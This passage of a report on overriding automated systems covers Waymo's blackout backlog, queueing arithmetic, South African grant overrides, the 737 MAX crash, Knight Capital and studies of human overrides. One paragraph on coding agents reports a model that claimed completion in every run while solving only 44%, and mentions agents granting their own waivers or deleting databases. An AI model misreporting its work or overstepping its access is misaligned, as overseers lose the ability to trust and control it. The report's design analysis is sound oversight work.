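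Mayor Daniel Lurie got through by texting Waymo's chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, at 5:46 pm about the car in front of the fire engine, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). He sent five such messages in three hours. The official channel had failed, so the city needed a personal contact, like the journalist who complained to people she knew at Meta. The same thing had happened during an emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

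Waymo's later account points to the backlog as the cause of the delays, although Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that several experts at first suspected the power cut had also disrupted mobile networks, so that cars could not reach the assistants. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Smith offered what he called speculation that companies may also handle a surge badly by failing to sort and reassign requests, which can make the delays much longer than a staff shortage alone would. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant who freed the car at the back of such a group would have achieved nothing until a colleague freed the one in front.

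The blackout was foreseeable. Waymo had already written a rule for dark signals, and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Axios that California "loses power all the time". Waymo also had a way to refer doubtful intersections to a person, but had not prepared for so many referrals at once.

### What Waymo and California changed

Waymo has since let staff mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars the reason the signals are dark and reduces requests. It also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. At a hearing in March 2026, company representatives apologised and described a new system for prioritising problems, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. They declined to say how long the cars had obstructed traffic, or when the company would have enough staff to respond faster.

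Marking the region is probably the most useful of these changes. Hundreds of cars were sending similar requests, and the assistants answered them one intersection at a time. Now someone who knows the power is out can resolve many of those requests with a single decision. That decision can also be wrong for many cars at once, for instance if some signals in the marked region still work, so the cars have to keep checking what their sensors detect.

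In April 2026 the California DMV adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles. According to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and give them access to a manual override in the car. Local emergency officials can order driverless cars out of an area, and companies must direct their fleets to leave within two minutes. The rules also set standards for remote staff and require companies to report immobilised vehicles.

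The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. Three days later, Waymo's cars were again stuck in heavy traffic around the city's Independence Day fireworks. Lurie wrote to the state that the manual overrides reportedly "did not work as designed", as quoted in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026). He asked for a working override and proof that the cars can cope with large incidents. Waymo replied that it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events and was working with officials on the lessons.

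### How a queue grows and shrinks

A short surge can cause a long delay. Suppose reviewers can handle 500 cases an hour, and 1,500 arrive each hour for two hours. The queue grows by 1,000 an hour and reaches 2,000. Arrivals then fall to 300 an hour, so the queue shrinks by 200 an hour and takes another ten hours to clear. If reviewers take cases in order, someone who joins at the end of the surge waits four hours.

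Over the twelve hours, cases spend a combined 12,000 hours in the queue, 10,000 of them after the surge has ended. An agency that sends its extra staff home as soon as arrivals return to normal will therefore be without them for most of the waiting. The table compares several responses.

| Response | Queue after two hours | Further time to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 10 hours |
| Reviewers handle 1,000 an hour during the surge | 1,000 | 5 hours |
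| Reviewers handle 700 an hour after the surge | 2,000 | 5 hours |
| During the surge, each review settles three similar cases | 0 | None |

Sorting cases by urgency changes who waits, though it does not shorten the queue. If 5% of the cases in the surge are urgent, 75 urgent cases arrive each hour, and reviewers who can handle 500 an hour could deal with them almost at once. The other cases would wait slightly longer. In San Francisco, the cars blocking an ambulance or a fire engine should have been first in the queue. Waiting can also create more work, as when a stalled car blocks the one behind it or a dispatcher has to call the hotline again.

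Average demand is a poor guide to how many reviewers an organisation needs. Suppose 300 requests arrive each hour, independently of one another, and each takes about two minutes. On average, ten reviewers will be busy. With 17 on duty, a standard queueing formula predicts that only about 3% of requests will have to wait. But if a power failure makes 200 cars send requests at the same moment, those 17 reviewers will need about 24 minutes to answer them all.

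Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, analysed remote centres that receive requests in batches and concluded that these centres need far fewer people than putting a safety driver in every car. Each batch in their analysis comes from a single car, which sends several people simulations of what might happen next. Handling a city full of cars that all stop at once is harder. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) considers a future in which software does all the driving in the United States. It compares an estimated 19,072 remote operators with the 147,000 requests they would receive if all the vehicles in question needed help at once, almost eight for each operator.

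Outsiders can't make this calculation for today's companies. All seven that Senator Markey's office questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in.

A system can also refer fewer cases when the queue is long. Saketos and colleagues prove that, in their model, the best policy is to refer a case only when the expected cost of an error exceeds the combined cost of the review and the extra congestion. In terms of Chow's rule, an additional waiting cost *w* changes the threshold to *h* + (*c* + *w*)/*L*. With the earlier figures and a waiting cost of 20, the threshold rises from 13% to 33%. The system would then decide a case with a 20% chance of error itself, although it would refer the same case to a person if there were no queue. In a test with medical questions, taking the queue into account reduced costs when reviewers could not keep up, and made no difference when they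 could.

This makes sense only if a doubtful decision now is better than a good one later. That may be true for a car at a dark intersection. But an agency that used the same formula for fraud accusations would accuse more people without review whenever its staff were busy. It could avoid this by making the wait less harmful.

### What should happen during the wait?

When a driverless car cannot safely continue, the safe default is to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition", such as standing at the roadside with the hazard lights on. Stopping reduces the risk that the car will hit something, but it can also create risks for everyone else.

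*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects incidents involving driverless cars from news reports and public records. After a fatal shooting in Austin, a driverless car stopped in the road and obstructed an ambulance crew. In San Francisco in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in the narrow streets of North Beach and could not move. During a storm in Austin, several cars pulled over as intended but partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. These incidents show how stopping can do harm, but not how often, and the collection leaves out crashes that stopping prevented. Tandon and colleagues want cars to follow a police officer's gestures and spoken instructions, so that someone at the scene can move them.

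Pulling over can also be dangerous. In October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her along the road. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit, and the company eventually stopped operating, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

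The safest default depends partly on how long the wait will be. Suppose that standing in a traffic lane does 1 unit of harm per minute, while pulling over carries an immediate risk worth 5 units and then does 0.1 units of harm per minute. Standing still is better for waits of up to 5 / 0.9 ≈ 5.6 minutes, and pulling over is better for longer waits. Waymo's cars could reasonably wait at the intersection when assistants replied promptly, but this became a poor choice once the backlog formed. A car can avoid this problem if it has an estimate of the likely delay, or if it pulls over after a fixed time without an answer. According to Senator Markey's office, several companies already design their cars to pull over if they cannot reach an assistant quickly enough.

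Smith argues that pausing in a busy lane, in a way a human driver would not, should not count as a safe state. He wants the industry's standard to set minimum requirements for a safe state. That would stop a company from treating a car as safe just because it has stopped, though on a narrow street with no free kerb a car may have nowhere better to go.

The same reasoning applies to decisions on paper. Suppose SASSA kept paying R370 a month to existing recipients who dispute a bank result. If the review takes three months and half of these people turn out not to qualify, SASSA would wrongly pay out an average of R555 per case. Stopping the grant would withhold the same average amount from people who do qualify, some of whom would have no other money for food. Other safe defaults include the pause on collecting disputed debts that Holmes recommended and the read-only mode that the Oversight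 Board suggested.

A default can also become the decision if nobody reviews the case. A new applicant whose file stays "under review" for a year has in effect been refused, without a reason or a right of appeal. A deadline would prevent this if passing it triggered something definite, such as a provisional payment.

An operator can sometimes avoid the queue by using the stop control before the exceptions arrive. *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its whole San Francisco service at 4 am on 23 November 2026, ahead of more storms. Its cars had again held up traffic during floods in the middle of that month. The pause kept cars from getting stuck, but it also left passengers to find another way to travel in bad weather. Smith had made this objection in July, when some residents wanted robotaxis off the streets during big events. He told ABC7 San Francisco that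 a janitor still has to get home in the middle of the night, and an emergency room technician still has to get to the hospital.

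## How should an override be built and documented?

A case can reach the right person in time and still go wrong because that person's controls do not work, as reportedly happened with the manual overrides in Waymo's cars. An override for the South African grant would need an official with the authority to use it, enough information for that official to decide, and a connection to the payment systems.

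### Who may use it, and what can they change?

The instructions must name the operators and state what each may do alone. SASSA might let any grants officer disregard burial money for one month, require two officers for a longer exemption, and bar officers from deciding their relatives' cases. Each officer would need a deputy for days off and a personal login, since a shared login would hide who made the decision.

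A second signature adds staff costs. Suppose a second officer costs R200 an hour and needs five minutes to check an override, or about R17 a case. If the override pays one month's grant of R370, the check saves money only if it stops a wrong payment in more than about 4.5% of cases. For a six-month exemption worth R2,220, that threshold falls to about 0.75%. This is a reason to let one officer approve a single month but require two for longer exemptions.

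Formal permission to override a system may not be enough. Herrmann argues that many employees will dare to reject a computer's result only if their organisation protects or even encourages such decisions. Chiodo and colleagues list a lack of courage among the ways human oversight fails, along with workflows that give the person too little power or time. They warn that a person with little control can become a "moral crumple zone", who takes the blame while the faulty system stays in use. An officer who can only choose "refuse" or "hold" should not be held responsible for the definition of income.

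Herrmann ranks interventions by the mental effort they demand. In case decisions, the easiest is to reject the output and wait for new information or a deadline, followed by changing the decision itself, and then changing the data, thresholds or rules for the current case only. It is harder still to explore what a change would do, to intervene in certain future cases, or to change several linked decisions. Herrmann derived this order from a theory of how people plan their actions and has not tested it. No one has yet built a complete interface of the kind he proposes, and the rare problems it is meant for are difficult to reproduce in a laboratory.

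The level of the override can change whether the grant is approved. Suppose R1,700 came into an applicant's account, of which R1,000 was for a burial. An officer who can only change "refuse" to "pay" would approve the grant and might never look at the other R700. An officer who can exclude the R1,000 and have the software recalculate would find that the remaining R700 still exceeds the R624 limit. Excluding the burial money corrects the mistake and leaves the rest of the rule in force.

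### What does the operator see?

Besides the bank's yes-or-no answer, the officer needs the date, amount and sender of the disputed deposit, the applicant's explanation, and the rule that produced the refusal. The applicant could send the relevant lines of a bank statement and keep the rest private.

The officer also needs to know what the software will do next. Herrmann wants an interface to always show whether the person or the system is in control, without relying on anyone's memory of its earlier state. For the grant, the screen might show that the refusal is on hold until Friday, that SASSA will make a provisional payment if nobody decides by then, and that excluding the deposit affects only February.

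### How does the decision take effect?

If an officer overturns a grant refusal in one database but the payment program reads another, the applicant still gets nothing. Chiodo and colleagues point out that whoever builds such a system must make sure the machine does not ignore the person's answer.

Teams that use AI coding agents also need a way to override the automated checks that run tests or look for security faults before an agent's change can join the main code. Sometimes a check fails for a reason unrelated to the change, such as an outage at an outside service, and a developer needs to grant an exception. At other times the checks pass but a reviewer wants to stop the change. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the change still goes through, from an effective gate, where the decision controls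 what the software can do next. She recommends testing the gate with a failure experiment. For example, a team could deliberately reject a harmless change and see whether it reaches the main code.

Jarmak ties a check's verdict to the exact versions of the code, the checking program and the environment in which it ran. An exception should be tied to them too, so if a developer waives a failed test and the agent then edits the code, the waiver should lapse, because the developer never saw the new version. The agent should not grant its own waivers. In one set of 1,750 runs that Jarmak cites, a model submitted work every time, but an outside test found that it had solved only 44% of the tasks. If a team gives an agent more freedom, Jarmak would expand it one step at a time within one class of action, so a good record with formatting errors would not allow the agent to waive a security scan.

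Two more of Jarmak's techniques apply to the grant. An automated process may still be running when a person takes over, and may overwrite the person's decision. To prevent this, Jarmak recommends a number that goes up whenever control of a task changes hands, with the protected system accepting changes only from the holder of the current number. If an officer's override raises the number on a file from 7 to 8, a delayed refusal still carrying a 7 has no effect. To prevent duplicates, a program records each intended action under a unique identity before carrying it out, so that after a crash its replacement can check whether the action already happened. Without this record, a failure at the wrong moment could mean the R370 is paid twice or not at all. Jarmak notes that the evidence for her recommendations varies in strength, but a team can easily test whether these two safeguards work in its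 own system.

### How long does it last, and who is told?

An override is safer if it ends automatically, because people can forget to end it themselves. Some truck drivers switch off their automatic emergency brake near motorway entrances, where cars joining in front of the truck can trigger it unnecessarily, and then forget to switch it back on. Herrmann suggests a button that pauses the brake for a set time, then turns it back on and signals that it is active.

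How long an override should last depends on the reason for it. A burial collection affects one month, but the church seamstress receives her customers' payments through her child's account, which will cause the same refusal every month. With one-month overrides, her child would have to apply twelve times a year. SASSA could instead exempt such payments for six months and send a reminder before the exemption ends.

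Other people who act on the system's output need to know about the override too. In Herrmann's example, a resident cancels a false burglar alarm, and the security company must be able to verify that the resident did it. At SASSA, a fraud investigator who found a payment despite a failed bank check might stop it again unless the file showed the officer's decision. The applicant should receive the decision with the reason and the month it covers, so she knows whether to expect the same trouble next time.

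### How is it reversed? The Boeing 737 MAX

Reversing an override usually means handing control back to the system. The operator may also need to undo something the system has already done, which a control that only halts the system cannot do. This happened on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX that crashed after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board.

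The aircraft had software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS was largely unknown until another 737 MAX, Lion Air flight 610, crashed in October 2018, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. Regulators then ordered airlines to give pilots Boeing's instructions for responding to unwanted stabiliser movement, but did not require formal training.

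Ethiopia's EAIB reconstructed the flight in its *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). Just after take-off, the left sensor for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right one read about 15. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS responded to the false reading by moving the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 units (lower numbers push the nose down). The captain tried to move it back with the electric trim switches on his control wheel, but he held them for only two seconds, which restored 0.2 units. When MCAS activated again, he held the switches for nine seconds and reversed its second movement, but not the first.

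The first officer then suggested using the cut-out switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor, and the captain agreed. The override worked: when MCAS issued another command a few seconds later, the stabiliser did not move. But the switches also disabled the pilots' own electric trim and left the stabiliser at 2.3 units, so they had to pull on their control columns with an average force of 94 pounds (43 kg) to keep the nose up.

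With the motor off, pilots can turn a wheel beside their seats to move the stabiliser by hand. The first officer tried this about a minute after the cut-out and said within five seconds that it was not working. Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* reports that investigators later found the wheel was "not movable" above 220 knots if the stabiliser was at least 2.5 degrees out of position. The aircraft was flying at 340 knots or more. Levin's *Ethiopia Says Boeing Pilot Training for Max Jet Was Inadequate* reports that pilots who re-created the flight in an Ethiopian simulator could not turn the wheels either, and that tests in a Boeing simulator suggested the same.

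The crew then appear to have reconnected the motor. The cockpit recorder picked up a click like that of the switches, and the flight recorder logged two short electric trim inputs, which it could log only with the motor connected. Five seconds after those inputs, MCAS moved the stabiliser to 1 unit, and the aircraft went into its final dive.

Investigators disagree about how much the crew contributed. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA (2023), agrees with the Ethiopian report's conclusions about MCAS but thinks the report neglected the crew's performance. In its formal comments, the BEA objects that the report names MCAS as the only probable cause. It faults the crew for not following the procedures for a stall warning and unreliable airspeed, for using too little electric trim, and for leaving the engines at take-off thrust. The US National Transportation Safety Board argued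 that a crew who managed the event properly with the procedures of the time could have recovered the aircraft.

The BEA's criticism suggests that the override was usable only within limits. In the BEA's view, too much speed and too little trim together made the forces on both the column and the wheel unmanageable. If the crew had reduced thrust and trimmed fully before disconnecting the motor, they might never have needed the wheel, or might have been able to turn it. But they would have had to do this in the right order, with a stall warning shaking the captain's column and a first officer with 361 hours of flying experience.

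Documentation was a separate problem. The NTSB says that 737 MAX operators had the information about MCAS four months before the crash, and the first officer's suggestion implies that he, at least, knew about the cut-out switches. But according to the BEA, the airline had sent out the information only through Logipad, an electronic system that could not confirm that crews had read and understood it. Better instructions and training might have led the crew to trim first and disconnect the motor afterwards, but could not have made the wheel turn at that speed.

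Designers therefore need to test an override in the state the system's mistake will have created. For the grant, that means testing it on someone the software has refused for three months and removed from the payment list. Cancelling the latest refusal would stop the harm from growing, but the officer also needs a way to restore the person to the list and pay the missing R1,110.

### A complete record

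The override for a burial deposit follows the simplest of three common patterns. An operator changes one decision, chooses a reason code and leaves the system running for everyone else. The record below is invented and is based on the assumption that SASSA has adopted Judge Twala's reading of "income" and written instructions to match.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record number | OV-2027-00418 |
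| Applicant | Ms N. M., existing recipient (identity number in linked file) |
| Month assessed | February 2027 |
| System's output | Refusal on 1 March, code "alternative_income_source_identified" |
| Basis of the output | Bank reported deposits above R624; bank check, version 14 |
| Applicant's explanation | "My brothers sent money for our father's burial." |
| Evidence | Statement lines showing two deposits of R500 on 10 February and one of R150 on 22 February; undertaker's receipt for R1,000 dated 12 February |
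| Decision | Exclude R1,000; count R150; pay R370 |
| Reason code | "burial_contribution" |
| Reason in words | "Receipt matches both deposits in amount and follows them by two days. Remaining R150 is under the limit." |
| Operator | Grants officer 2217; declares no connection to the applicant |
| Authority | Override instruction 3.2: one officer may exclude up to R5,000 of burial money for one month |
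| Time | Request 2 March, 09:40; decision 3 March, 11:15 |
| Duration | February only; the March check runs as usual |
| Effect | Payment system accepted the instruction on 3 March at 11:16; bank confirmed payment on 5 March |
| People told | Applicant, by text message and letter; fraud team, through a note on the file |
| Reversal | A supervisor may cancel before payment; afterwards SASSA must hear the applicant before recovering money |
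| Review | In random sample; supervisor 0093 agreed on 19 March |
| Use for rule changes | 61st use of this code in the month; policy team examines any code used more than 50 times |

The record keeps the original refusal beside the officer's decision, whereas a workaround like the false parameters Strong and Miller mention would hide the refusal. The payment system and the bank have to supply the entry for the override's effect, because the officer knows only that she pressed the button.

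SASSA should keep a similar record when an officer declines to override. Otherwise it would know that officers accepted 61 burial explanations but not how many they rejected. A rejected applicant also needs the reason in order to appeal.

### Reason codes or free text?

Reason codes are quick to choose and easy to count, but someone has to write the list in advance, so it will not cover unanticipated cases. Officers in a hurry may also pick the first code that seems close enough. Free text can describe unexpected cases, but it takes longer, and officers may write too little to be useful or include private details about the applicant's family.

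A long list of codes is hard to use, but a few short questions can replace it. Chiodo and colleagues note that asking someone 20 yes-or-no questions is far more practical than presenting the million or so combinations of answers as a single list. An officer could answer three questions about what the money was for, whom it belonged to and what proof there was. If each question has five possible answers, the officer reads 15 options instead of 125.

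A reason code commits the officer to a particular ground at the time of the decision. If the instructions allow exemptions for burials and for money held for others, the officer should have to state which one applies, and a model's later guess cannot replace that statement. The main argument for codes used to be that they made overrides easy to count. AI has weakened that argument, because a language model can sort thousands of short explanations into groups, including groups that the designers of the code list never considered.

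Recording both a reason code and a sentence of explanation takes little time. If a sentence takes 30 seconds to type, 10,000 overrides a year require about 83 hours of typing. The sentence is most valuable when the officer chooses "other", so the form should require it then, even if it accepts a code alone for the most routine cases. A rise in the use of "other" may be the first sign of a new kind of exception.

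### Break-glass access to medical records

Hospitals limit who can open a patient's record, but an emergency doctor may need to see the allergies of someone she has never treated. "Break-glass" access, named after the glass over a fire alarm, lets her override the restriction. The system displays a warning that she lacks normal permission, prompts her for a reason and opens the record immediately. It also logs what she reads and alerts someone, often a privacy officer, who can review the access afterwards.

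In the United States, the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires healthcare providers and other organisations it covers to have an emergency access procedure for obtaining necessary electronic health information. It does not prescribe break-glass access, which may not be enough because a doctor can override a permission only while the records system is running. For a power cut or a cyberattack, the hospital also needs a fallback, such as recent patient summaries on a separate computer or on paper. The rule also requires a unique identity for each user and a way to record and examine system activity, both of which a hospital needs to review break-glass access.

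Every step required before access slows staff down. Suppose staff break the glass 200 times a day. A ten-second prompt would take about 33 minutes of staff time daily, while waiting five minutes for a privacy officer's approval would add nearly 17 hours of delay, some of it while patients need urgent care. The prompt still does some good, because it makes the doctor pause and reminds her that someone may ask about the access later.

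Reviewing accesses afterwards also takes time: at three minutes each, 200 a day take ten hours. If staff come to use break-glass access routinely, nobody will be able to read the whole log. A hospital could review every access to the record of a colleague, a relative or a public figure, and a random sample of the rest. The prospect of review has to deter staff from opening records out of curiosity, because review can't undo the disclosure.

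Break-glass access therefore permits irreversible harm, because a delay could do worse harm. But when an AI agent is about to delete a company's database, waiting ten minutes for approval usually does little harm, while the deletion may be permanent. Jarmak describes an incident in which a single failure could reach both the main data and the recovery copy, and says that a warning in the agent's instructions does not reduce such access. The agent must get approval before deleting the database, and the backup should be somewhere it cannot reach.

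### The stop control and Knight Capital

An operator often has to use a stop control before anyone understands the fault. Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, had no procedure for doing this when its software failed on 1 August 2012. The facts below come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission settlement order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

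Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the stock exchanges. In late July, Knight installed new code on the router's servers to prepare for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No written procedure required a colleague to check. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on.

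Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the old function. When the market opened on 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server, and Power Peg began sending small orders without stopping. From 212 customer orders, the router produced more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with unwanted positions of $3.5 billion in shares bought and $3.15 billion in shares sold short, and lost more than $460 million.

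From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit was not connected to the router, so exceeding it did not stop the orders. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the trades came from.

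The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned and none to guide staff through a serious incident. The technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers still had the old Power Peg code, which then started running there too.

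Staff can stop a malfunctioning system without the correct diagnosis that a repair requires. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect such a system from the market. The loss averaged about $10 million for each minute of the fault, although Knight's final loss also depended on the prices at which it got rid of the shares. Suppose that pausing the router for ten minutes would cost $500,000 in lost business, and that ten more minutes of the fault would cost $100 million. Stopping is then worthwhile if the chance of such a fault exceeds 0.5%. A technician who sees thousands of trades for every customer order can be far surer than that, but may hesitate to disconnect a large broker from the market unless a written rule permits it.

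The instructions for a stop control should name the people on duty who may use it without asking, and the signs that require them to use it. They should also cover the problems that will remain after the stop. Stopping the router would not have sold the shares Knight had already bought, just as pausing Waymo's service did not move the stalled cars. Some stops can be triggered automatically. The SEC suggested comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it, and Knight already had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies in one of its trading groups.

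Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges in the SEC's first case under its rule on brokers' access to the markets (SEC, 2013).

### From repeated overrides to a changed rule

Knight had also missed a chance to learn from an earlier failure. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally kept using weekend test data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed the system involved and added the test data to a checklist, but did not check whether its other systems could also send wrong orders. The SEC criticised Knight for preventing only the exact problem that had just occurred.

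An agency can read its override records too narrowly. If SASSA wrote a rule only for burials, the seamstress's child would still need an override, even though both refusals occur because the bank check treats every deposit as the account holder's income. Grouping reason codes by the cause of the mistake makes such a link easier to see.

Herrmann treats frequent, similar interventions as a sign that the system needs a permanent change, but they can have other explanations. If one office out of forty grants 600 of 1,000 burial overrides, a supervisor should first find out whether that office is too generous or has accepted forged receipts, or whether the other offices do not know that the override exists. If every office grants them at a similar rate, the problem is more likely to be the rule.

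Organizations can test a new rule on old cases before relying on it. In one of Herrmann's examples, a factory operator wants to raise the threshold for a pump alarm and first checks whether the alarm would still have gone off before earlier breakdowns. SASSA could do the same with a rule that automatically excludes burial deposits of up to R2,000 when a registered undertaker confirms the payment. Suppose the rule would have settled 3,000 of last year's 4,000 requests, and officers had accepted 2,970 of these. At ten minutes each, the rule would have saved 500 hours of work, worth R100,000 at the earlier wage. It would also have paid 30 grants that officers refused, at a total cost of R11,100, though some of those refusals may have been mistakes.

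The test relies on next year's applicants behaving like last year's. Once people learn that an undertaker's confirmation is enough, some may arrange false ones, so officers should keep checking a random sample.

Someone also has to approve the change. Herrmann wants people with the relevant expertise to examine a proposed reconfiguration, even if the software suggested it, and to tell users about it, because it may change what their later interventions do. SASSA could probably adopt the undertaker rule itself if Twala's definition of income stands.

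Because the rule settles three in four requests, burial overrides should fall to about a quarter of their previous number after the change. If they do not, officers can check the new requests to see whether undertakers are failing to confirm payments or the software is not applying the rule.

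## Do people who override make better decisions than the system?

An override can work as designed and still replace a good decision with a bad one. A grants officer who is allowed to disregard burial money might also disregard a salary after hearing a sad story. Psychologists have compared human judgement with formulas since the 1950s, and even simple formulas have often made better predictions. Paul Meehl, who did much to start this research, also described a case where anyone should ignore the formula.

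### The professor's broken leg

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Meehl imagined a sociologist whose formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. The sociologist then hears that the professor has just broken a leg. The formula does not include broken legs because nobody in the sociologist's data had one. If one person in a thousand has a broken leg on a given evening, a sample of 700 people has about an even chance of containing none.

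A broken leg is a good reason to override the formula because it is easy to verify and is almost enough on its own to determine the prediction. Most reasons people give for an exception are weaker. Suppose an observer recognises every real broken leg but also sees what looks like an equally strong reason to stay at home on 2% of ordinary evenings. In 1,000 evenings, the observer overrides the formula once correctly and about 20 times because of a false alarm. On those 20 evenings, the formula would have been right 18 times and the observer is right twice, so the observer loses 16 correct predictions and gains only one from the real broken leg. To break even, the observer would have to keep false alarms to about one in 800 evenings.

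Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) concluded in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* that clinicians who were free to depart from a formula found too many exceptions. Nearly every case has some unusual feature, so a person who looks for a reason to treat it differently can usually find one. People also get little feedback on their mistakes. For example, a manager who rejects an applicant never sees how that applicant would have performed.

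However, some formulas leave out common facts. People who fail South Africa's bank check are often holding money for somebody else, so an officer who asks about this has less reason to fear false alarms than Meehl's sociologist does.

### Hiring against the test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced an online job test but let managers hire against its result. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red. The firms employed people for simple service work, similar to data entry or call-centre jobs, and the median employee left after 99 days. People hired after the test was introduced stayed about 25% longer than those hired before.

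For each hire, the researchers counted one exception for every better-rated applicant who went without a job. Some managers had few applicants rated green, the higher rating, so the researchers divided the exceptions by the largest number possible for that group. Suppose four green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. The yellow hire passed over three greens, which makes three exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made 2 × 4 = 8, so this manager's exception rate is 3/8, or 38%. The average rate was 22%.

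Among 445 managers and about 91,000 hires, managers who made more exceptions to the hiring test made worse hires. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation (about 10 percentage points) higher hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time, or about a week less for a typical employee. If managers had made exceptions only when they had better information than the test, those who made more of them should have had better hires.

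The firms did not assign exceptions at random, and the data don't include job offers, so some managers may have hired a yellow applicant only after the greens had declined. But the pattern held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs. They also compared workers hired as exceptions with better-rated applicants whom the same manager first passed over and then hired in a later month. The passed-over greens and yellows stayed 12% to 14% longer than the reds hired before them. Passed-over greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired before them, a difference that could be due to chance.

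The researchers found no sign that exceptions raised output per hour at the firms that measured it, so managers do not seem to have been choosing people who would leave sooner but work better. The managers did not supervise the people they hired, and the jobs were simple. The researchers think a manager's own impressions may be more useful when the work is complex.

### Bail judges

A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. They detained about 12% of the defendants the algorithm would have released, and released more than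 half of those it would have detained.

A judge may override simply because she wants to release more people than the algorithm's designers did. To separate this preference from skill, the researchers held the release rate fixed. They compared a judge who released 80% of defendants, for example, with an algorithm that released the 80% with the lowest scores.

Defendants in jail cannot miss court, so nobody knows how those whom the judge detained but the algorithm would have released would have behaved. The court assigned judges to cases almost at random, which lets researchers estimate the missing outcomes by comparing judges. Suppose one judge releases 80% of low-scoring defendants, and 10% of those released get into trouble. A second judge, with similar defendants, releases 90%, and 11% get into trouble. Extending the line through these two points suggests that about 12% would get into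 trouble if a judge released everyone. The answer depends on how one extends the line, but several methods gave similar results. Without this estimate, anywhere from 0% to 98% of the judges could have been worse than the algorithm, depending on what one assumes about the detained defendants.

Angelova and colleagues found that judges' overrides of an algorithm raised the rate of misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

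The better judges overrode about as often as the others, and in cases whose records looked similar. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on a defendant's mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker judges put more on demographic facts such as race. Court records showed that the weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more unrelated low-risk defendants. Years of experience made little difference, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

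The judges in this study averaged only about 110 overrides each over more than three years, so a court that used their results to let only the best judges override could easily mistake luck for skill.

These judges also had little chance to learn a decisive fact that the system lacked. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. A judge who questioned defendants properly might learn more, but might also hear more misleading stories.

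Research on departures from medical guidelines is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite one study in which most departures from the guidelines for a heart-rhythm disorder had no measurable justification, and many doctors' decisions were no better than random. In another study they cite, doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication, perhaps because they knew more.

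### A retail experiment

Shops can test overrides in a randomised experiment more easily than courts can, since a mistake costs only money. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a car parts retailer that used a software tool to make product decisions. For each product, the experiment randomly assigned each store to follow either the tool's decision or the merchant's.

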